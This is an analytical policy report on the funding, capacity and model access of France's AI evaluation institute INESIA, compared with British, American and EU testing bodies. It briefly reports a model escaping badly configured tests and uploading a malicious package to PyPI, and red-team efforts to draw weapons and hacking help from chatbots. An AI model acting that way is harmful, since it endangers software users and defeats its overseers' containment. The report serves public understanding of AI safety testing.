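Tracking of the spending improved in the second phase because all the money came from one plan. The office that runs France 2030 introduced better tools in 2024 and sends Parliament quarterly financial reports. Still, the auditors found that figures from different bodies did not always match, and that no document covered the whole public effort on AI. They had recommended a summary budget document in 2023.

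The problem continued into the finance bill for 2027, where Boero could not clearly find the €655 million of the June 2026 AI plan. Since a sum 18 times the amount programmed for INESIA was also hard to trace, the difficulty of tracing the institute's money is weak evidence of how the government regards AI safety.

### The €36 million for INESIA

The Cour des comptes lists INESIA as one of 19 schemes in the second phase, with a programmed budget of €36 million. The entry shows no commitments or payments as of 30 June 2025.

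The €36 million is dedicated funding, because a France 2030 budget assigned it to INESIA by name. LNE probably meant this money when it said in February 2025 that INESIA was "supported by France2030". Describing INESIA as having no funding was therefore misleading by mid-2025, though accurate in the narrow sense that nobody had received any. The auditors do not say when the money was earmarked, so the government may have set the amount only after the launch.

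France 2030 usually pays through an operator, such as Bpifrance or the national research funding agency, which signs agreements with the recipients. The government had not yet chosen an operator for the €36 million, so nobody could sign the agreements. INESIA's lack of legal personality did not prevent payment, since the recipients would presumably be its members.

Five months without a commitment was not unusual, since most schemes in the second phase took one to three years to go from announcement to first commitment. Decisions above €15 million need the approval of France 2030's executive committee and then the Prime Minister, which takes several months. Two other schemes, €27 million for uses of generative AI and €40 million for research chairs, had also committed nothing by mid-2025. The government awarded the generative AI money that summer and postponed the research chairs to the third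 phase of the strategy.

It is unclear which of these paths INESIA's money followed. The €13.5 million research programme that Inria launched in September 2026 may be the first part of it. The programme is funded by the same plan, covers the same subject and is led by an INESIA member. Its funding would also fall just below the €15 million threshold and so need fewer approvals. If the programme is part of the €36 million, €22.5 million remains. But LaLIST's notice of the launch does not link the programme to that sum, which the government may have reduced or cancelled. It had already cut funding for the university clusters from €450 million to €360 million, and for the company scheme from €25 million to €10 million.

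On paper, INESIA did reasonably well. Its €36 million was the ninth-largest of the 19 budgets, just below the €40 million for extending Jean Zay, a public supercomputer, and made up 3.4% of the phase's total budget. Canada assigned about 2% of an AI package to its safety institute, but the comparison is rough because the percentages depend heavily on what each government includes in its total.

The state also paid for testing outside INESIA. The second phase included €7.4 million for European facilities where developers can test AI systems for health, farming, cities and manufacturing. Adding this to INESIA's funding would raise the share for testing to about 4.1%. In the first phase, the state funded a research challenge on making critical AI systems secure and reliable, which produced more than a hundred software components.

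The auditors' brief comments on trustworthy AI were favourable. They judged the progress to be real, and one of their ten recommendations was to carry out and continue the commitments in this area. In the accompanying text, they asked the government to put INESIA and some other initiatives into practice. They were writing in November 2025, nine months after INESIA's launch, so they evidently thought much remained to be done.

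In the first phase, the state ran about a dozen "AI challenges" in which companies and public bodies sponsored the development of an AI solution. The DGE later found that sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously evaluated how robust the solutions were for the intended use. Spending on evaluation can therefore save some of the money spent on development, so the two are not simply in competition.

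### Supercomputers, Notre IA and cyber defence

The state has since made several larger commitments. One is Alice Recoque, a new public supercomputer that is commonly said to cost €554 million over five years. The Cour des comptes reports that France's cloud strategy and EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, are sharing the cost of building it by the end of 2026. The French state's share is therefore less than €554 million.

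The June 2026 plan, "Notre IA" ("Our AI"), mainly covers the state's own use of AI. Alliancy's *Avec « Notre IA », l’État accélère sa mue souveraine dans l’intelligence artificielle* reports that the plan adds €655 million under France 2030. The government wants a single chatbot, the Assistant, available to all public employees by the end of 2026. The chatbot runs on technology from Mistral and the French cloud company Outscale. The government also plans a platform of public data for AI and wider use of the defence ministry's AI portal. The domestic intelligence agency is to replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product.

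Before the plan, DINUM, the state's digital directorate, estimated that it would cost about €100 million a year to provide secure infrastructure and basic generative AI tools for all public employees and to expand the use of the ministries' most mature projects. At that rate, the plan's €655 million would last about six and a half years. This is only a rough comparison, because the plan also covers other work and Alliancy doesn't give the plan's duration.

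In January 2027 Ariane, the national authority for the state's AI and digital technology, will replace DINUM. It will direct the state's digital strategy, define a common technical base and coordinate investment so that ministries don't each build their own tools. Ariane will choose and deploy AI systems for the state and will not be a regulator. INESIA's members, by contrast, test AI systems regardless of who uses them.

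The state's own AI spending overlaps somewhat with evaluation. Ariane will have a scientific and ethics committee, whose tasks will include assessing the effects of the technologies the state uses. The Assistant is also meant to run whichever models are most reliable, so somebody has to measure their reliability. When 10,000 public employees tried the Assistant last year, 80% said they wanted more tools of this kind, but that doesn't show how often it gives a wrong answer or whether an outsider could make it reveal confidential data. INESIA's members could test for both, though Alliancy's account does not mention any such role for them.

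In April 2026, the government announced €200 million from France 2030 for AI in cyber defence. This spending is closer to INESIA's field, though it is more for protecting networks than for testing AI.

### The same programme as 0.012% or 7%

The table compares both sums for evaluation with the main totals. The €13.5 million funds a research programme that has started, and the €36 million is what the government set aside for INESIA. One may include the other, so adding them could count some money twice.

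| Compared with | Period | Source of money | €13.5 million is | €36 million is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €109 billion of investment pledges | No end date | Mostly private | 0.012% | 0.033% |
| €10 billion through Bpifrance | To 2029 | Public investment | 0.14% | 0.36% |
| €3.4 billion for AI across France 2030 | To the end of 2024 | Public | 0.40% | 1.1% |
| €1,055 million for the strategy's second phase | 2023–2025 | Public | 1.3% | 3.4% |
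| €655 million for Notre IA | Not published | Public | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| €554 million for Alice Recoque | Five years | French and European public | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| €200 million for AI in cyber defence | Not published | Public | 6.8% | 18% |

The €13.5 million for evaluation is 1.2% of a rounded €1.1 billion, about a hundred times its share of the private pledges. Its share of the Notre IA money is 166 times its share of the pledges, and its share of the cyber defence money is 545 times. The amount for evaluation is the same in each comparison, so a critic could correctly cite the smallest share and a minister the largest.

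The 3.4% is the most meaningful figure in the table because the €36 million for evaluation is part of the €1,055 million, which the state divided among 19 schemes. In the other rows, the evaluation money is, or may be, outside the total. For example, the €13.5 million programme began after the second phase was due to end, so the 1.3% is based on money from different years. However, the 3.4% is based on planned spending, and at 30 June 2025 none of the money actually committed was for INESIA.

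Comparing annual figures would be fairer, but few of the durations are known. Alice Recoque's €554 million comes to about €111 million a year. The annual cost of the €13.5 million programme would be 4.1% of that if it lasts three years and 2.4% if it lasts five. The Cour des comptes calculated that the state committed an average of about €280 million a year to the whole strategy from 2023 to 2025. The programme's annual cost would be 1.6% of that over three years and 1.0% over five.

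The comparison with the pledges is even less certain, because we don't know how many years either sum covers. The share would be tiny under any plausible assumption, but if investors spent the €109 billion over ten years and Inria spent its money in three, the annual share would be 0.041%, more than three times the ratio of the two totals.

### Does the contrast show the state's priorities?

A critic might argue that a government's spending shows its priorities, and that France cares far more about building AI than about testing it. The general principle is sound, because a minister can praise safety without spending anything, while money spent on testing can't be used for anything else.

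The comparison with the €109 billion does not support the argument, because most of that money is private and the state could not have moved it to evaluation. The state's help to investors is some evidence of its priorities, but the cost of that help is a small fraction of €109 billion.

Another objection to the comparison is that computing equipment is expensive, while testing relies mainly on people. The state's AI strategy set aside €40 million to extend the Jean Zay supercomputer and €10 million for the engineers who help researchers use it. The smaller sum for engineers doesn't show that the government considers them less important, since many researchers would struggle to use the machine without them. Similarly, an evaluation team could be large enough for its work and still cost far less than a supercomputer.

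The objection has limits, because testing large models takes computing power as well as people. The Cour des comptes reports that demand for the extended Jean Zay supercomputer was more than five times the available capacity, partly because of the training and evaluation of large language models. Testers may therefore have to compete with developers for the same machine. Some of the money for public supercomputers supports evaluation, so the official share understates evaluation spending, but nobody has published how much computing time testers receive.

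The ratios also leave out the salaries that INESIA's members pay from their ordinary budgets. Including them would raise the figure for evaluation, though probably not close to the figures for research or computing. The missing durations matter because comparing several years' money with one year's can distort the gap in either direction.

Three pieces of evidence about the government's priorities remain after these objections, and they support different conclusions. The €36 million planned for the institute is evidence against the critic's view. If the government had wanted the institute only for show, it would probably not have planned to give it more than three times as much as its scheme for bringing AI into companies, even though bringing AI into companies was supposed to be a main aim of the second phase.

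The critic's case is stronger on the pace of spending. The government announced the extension of Jean Zay in June 2023, made its first commitment that December and had paid almost all of the €40 million by mid-2025. Inria's research programme started nearly 20 months after INESIA's launch. Buying more processors for an existing machine is simpler than organising four public bodies, and 20 months is within the normal range for France 2030. Even so, the state can evidently act faster when it knows what it wants to buy and wants it soon.

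New spending is probably the best test of the government's priorities, because older budgets reflect decisions it may no longer agree with. The €655 million for Notre IA came 16 months after INESIA's launch, by which time AI models were much more capable. Alliancy does not mention any of it going to INESIA or to independent testing. Officials may have considered the earlier €36 million sufficient, or some of the new money may pay for tests of the Assistant. If the government has cancelled the €36 million or left most of it unspent, that would be much stronger evidence than any comparison with the €109 billion that evaluation is a low priority.

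## Do INESIA's means limit what it can do?

INESIA's members can do most of the work in their 2026–2027 plan with the staff and equipment they already have. They are much less able to test the most capable American models before release, but only partly because of money. In April 2026 ANSSI had no access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic had decided not to release publicly, while a US government centre with a budget of about $10 million a year apparently had access.

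### What testers of a frontier model need

Testers need specialist staff, computing power, a secure place to work and access to the model itself.

The British AI Security Institute shows how varied an evaluation institute's staff have to be. La Nación's *Un laboratorio del gobierno de Gran Bretaña busca los peligros que acechan* puts its workforce at nearly 100, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and mentions weapons inspectors, epidemiologists and cryptography experts. Its "red team", which attacks AI systems, tries to make chatbots explain how to turn anthrax into a weapon. If a chatbot provides instructions, someone has to be able to judge whether they would work. The job also takes patience, since the team needed six hours to get hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT.

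INESIA can draw on ANSSI for expertise in cyberattacks, on LNE's fifteen or so evaluation specialists for test design and on Inria for research. None of its members specialises in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so it would have to borrow experts in those fields from elsewhere in the state. It is also unclear how many of the members' own specialists could put aside all their other work when there is a new model to test.

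The computing that testers need depends on where the model runs. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and the tester mostly pays for use. If an agent attempts 100 tasks ten times each at an assumed €20 per attempt, the bill is €20,000, which even a small institute could afford. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, has to run on the tester's own machines. A model with 600 billion parameters stored at one byte each would need at least eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and more in practice. French researchers can use machines of that size but have to share them. LeMagIT's *INESIA* reports that LNE and Inria signed an agreement in 2024, days after the Seoul summit, to create tests and the infrastructure to run them. It is unclear how much of that infrastructure now exists.

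Testers need a secure facility because they handle confidential models and dangerous answers, and because the model itself might cause harm during a test. According to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Outside testers could make the same mistake as the developer. Security is probably INESIA's strongest point, because the SGDSN oversees the state's classified computer systems and ANSSI handles malicious software every day. But there is no public sign that either has set aside a facility for testing AI models.

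The tests an evaluator can run depend on its access to the model. Any customer can question a released model, which shows how well its safeguards hold. Testers need a version with reduced safeguards to learn what the model could do without them, and usually only the developer can supply one. Testers who have the weights can also retrain the model or study its inner workings. INESIA's members can question public models as customers do, and no known agreement with an American developer gives them more access.

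### What the British and American institutes spend

An opinion column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, puts the British institute's government funding in 2025 at £240 million and its annual budget at about £66 million. La Nación puts the institute's state backing at £360 million. These figures are compatible if the larger sums cover several years, since £240 million would cover about 3.6 years at £66 million a year. Both newspapers put the annual funding of the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at $10 million. At the exchange rate La Nación uses, the British institute's annual budget is almost nine times as large.

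These figures all come from the press, so they are safer to treat as orders of magnitude than as exact budgets. NIST's announcement of CAISI's latest agreements with developers, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, includes no budget figures.

The British figures imply about £660,000 per employee. Salaries can't account for most of that, so the British institute must spend heavily on things such as computing and outside research. A hundred people at an assumed €100,000 each would cost €10 million a year. The €36 million that France 2030 set aside for INESIA would pay them for about three and a half years, with nothing left for computing. France therefore planned enough money for a serious testing team, but not for an institute on the British scale.

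CAISI is the more useful comparison for France because it achieves a lot with little money of its own. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Experts from across the US government may take part in its tests and advise it through a joint task force. If their own agencies pay them, CAISI's $10 million leaves out part of the cost, just as INESIA's accounts leave out the time its members give.

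### Who could test Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic wrote in its technical report on Mythos Preview that it had restricted the model to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because of the large increase in its capabilities. More than 40 companies and organisations received it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). La Nación reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

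CAISI probably has access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but this is unconfirmed. Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) cited a Politico report that CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability, but Reuters could not verify the report. The Miami Herald noted that neither Anthropic nor the government had said which federal agencies, if any, had early access.

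If the report is right, money does not explain who got Mythos. Two people told Axios that CISA, the main American cyber defence agency, did not have it. The Trump administration had proposed cutting as much as $707 million from CISA's budget, so the agency must have had at least that much, some 70 times CAISI's funding. ANSSI was not short of money either. Its director general, Vincent Strubel, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 30 April that the agency had no access to Mythos and was relying on indirect accounts (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

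Prior agreements fit the April pattern better. CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it already had experience testing models before release. An existing agreement settles who may see the results and how testers connect to the model, which matters when a launch is days away. CISA got a briefing from Anthropic but, as far as is known, had no such agreement.

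Reputation and agreements are hard to separate, because developers have more reason to sign with testers who find problems. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, including Mythos, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos*. The institute passes its findings to the developer, which can then fix the problems. It has also hired former employees of OpenAI and Google, who know how such companies work. Money helped indirectly, by paying for the years of work that made the institute useful to developers.

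Home jurisdiction explains a good deal of what happened after April, but less about April itself, when a British body had the model and a large American one did not. In early June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using its most advanced model, and the company took it offline until the ban ended late that month, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. *Dependance Day ?* (2026), by the French government's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, described the suspension as unilateral and without notice.

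The British institute then lost some of its own early access to models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute the model for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days, and points out that the institute has no legal power to demand a model.

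Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the British institute had more capacity overall than CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Nobody suggested that the institute had become worse at testing. The best-funded institute could therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to its means.

These are only a few cases, and developers seldom explain their choices. But a larger budget in early 2026 would probably not have given INESIA access to Mythos Preview by April. More money in 2024 might have, by paying for a team that developers would have known by the time Anthropic chose its testers.

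### Sportisse's answer: better tests and closer relations

Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, took a similar view in November 2026, according to Alliancy. He wanted closer relations with developers and thought good French tests were the way to earn them. The British institute won its place in roughly this way. But the approach is slow, and scientific credibility would not have overridden the American order of June.

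Sportisse is worried by developers' refusal to share model weights. This limits some research, but he overstated the problem if he meant that testers can do little without the weights. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and testers can measure many dangerous capabilities with these.

INESIA can test some models without their developers' permission. Mistral publishes many of its models with open weights, as do the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. INESIA's members could download these models, remove the safeguards and measure what the models can do without them. Strubel told the inquiry that other developers were already reaching levels comparable to Mythos. If open-weight models keep following the leading models, such tests would give France an early, though incomplete, idea of what attackers will soon be able to use.

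Mistral would be a good place to start. In July 2026 it came last of nine companies in a ranking of AI risk management by the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank. Mistral objected that the method penalised open-weight models, and the think tank's president complained that the company had not answered the questionnaire. The public would learn more from a careful French test of Mistral's models than from that argument. France also has the advantage of home jurisdiction over Mistral, as the United States does over Anthropic. But the DGE has an interest in the company's success, so it would be especially important to publish the method. INESIA could also show good results from this work to American developers.

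### The European Commission can demand access

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with systemic risks. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No national institute in Europe has a comparable power over these models.

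The first well-known case of EU-level testing does not appear to have used the Commission's power to evaluate models under Article 92 of the AI Act. On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 after months of discussions with Anthropic. Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the tests and credited cooperation with the company. Clubic presents the tests as one of the first practical uses of Article 55, but that article sets out developers' duties. The Article 92 power belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA, so the tests are not evidence that it works.

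Negotiation produced very uneven results. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 five months after Anthropic's first announcement, but it got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only about a week after launch. By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe obtient enfin l'accès à Mythos, le puissant modèle IA d'Anthropic*.

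The legal route also has gaps. The AI Act covers models that developers place on the EU market, so it may not apply to one that a company shares with only a few partners, nearly all of them American. A developer could also put off a European evaluation by delaying its launch in Europe, though it would lose customers there. And if Washington again barred foreigners from a model, Anthropic would have to disobey one government or the other.

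A national institute could help the Commission test models, which is where it is weakest. ActuIA reports that the EU chose to impose legal duties on developers instead of building its own team to attack models. The Commission can demand access to a model, and INESIA's members employ some of the people who could test it. Specialists from ANSSI or LNE could serve as the Commission's independent experts, or supply cybersecurity tests and questions in French. They could also test the public version of a model and pass on any worrying results, which might give the Commission grounds for a formal request. France and Germany plan to support the Commission's AI Office, which suggests they may offer this kind of help.

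France would still not control the process. The Commission decides which models to evaluate and why, and its aim is to enforce the AI Act. If the SGDSN wanted to know within a week whether a new model could break into hospital networks, it could not count on a European investigation being finished by then.

In June 2026 Patricia Lemoine, a member of the Assemblée nationale, asked the government for its position on ENISA's access to the Mythos model. In *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, she warned that letting a company subject to American law scan sensitive French systems could reveal the country's weaknesses. That is a good reason for caution about using Mythos to search real networks for flaws, but a much weaker objection to testing it on a mock network, as evaluators need to do.

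### The case that pooled agencies are enough

The founding announcement, reproduced in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*, gives INESIA three broad fields of work. Most of this work concerns systems already on sale, and the government never promised that INESIA would test every frontier model. Regulators need sound tests and someone to explain them, and LNE can provide both without access to unreleased models. ANSSI's work on the security of AI products, the library for evaluating detectors, and the open challenges don't require that access either.

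Some of the hardest problems would remain even if INESIA had all the access it wanted. Strubel told the inquiry that no existing method can give AI systems security guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software, and that this problem was a priority for INESIA. When an AI system behaves strangely, investigators often can't tell an attack from a malfunction. Correcting the fault requires retraining the model, not just patching the software. These are research problems, and a public research institute working with a cybersecurity agency is a sensible team to work on them.

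CAISI's example helps this case too, because it shows that a small centre can borrow expertise from other agencies and still test leading models.

### The case that they are not

The case against pooling is strongest for systemic risks. Outsiders still rely on what developers tell them about the most serious of these risks, and better methods alone will not change this if INESIA's members can't apply them to the models that pose the risks.

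Strubel's testimony shows how this dependence can limit what ANSSI can verify. Relying on indirect accounts, he said that a model like Mythos could help find and exploit flaws but that a human still had to conduct the complete attack. Within weeks, La Nación reported the British institute's finding that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert more than 20 hours. The two statements may be compatible, since a test network is usually easier to attack than a real one with people defending it, but ANSSI could not check this by running the model against a better-defended network.

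Time is the other difficulty. The British institute published its findings on Mythos within a week of the announcement. To match that, INESIA would need people from several organisations to be free in the same week, with permission to see the same confidential material. CAISI can borrow experts more easily because it already has a core organisation that signs agreements and receives the models, while INESIA has only its pool of experts.

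The case for pooling therefore holds for the four projects that support regulators and probably for the four on performance and shared tools, but it is weaker for the three on systemic risks, agents and the international network. France could fill much of that gap with a small permanent team, inside ANSSI or another member, that could sign for access to a model and start work the same day. Fifteen people at €100,000 each would cost €1.5 million a year, so the €36 million planned for INESIA would pay their salaries for 24 years. The government would also have to release the posts and persuade developers to sign, neither of which depends mainly on money.
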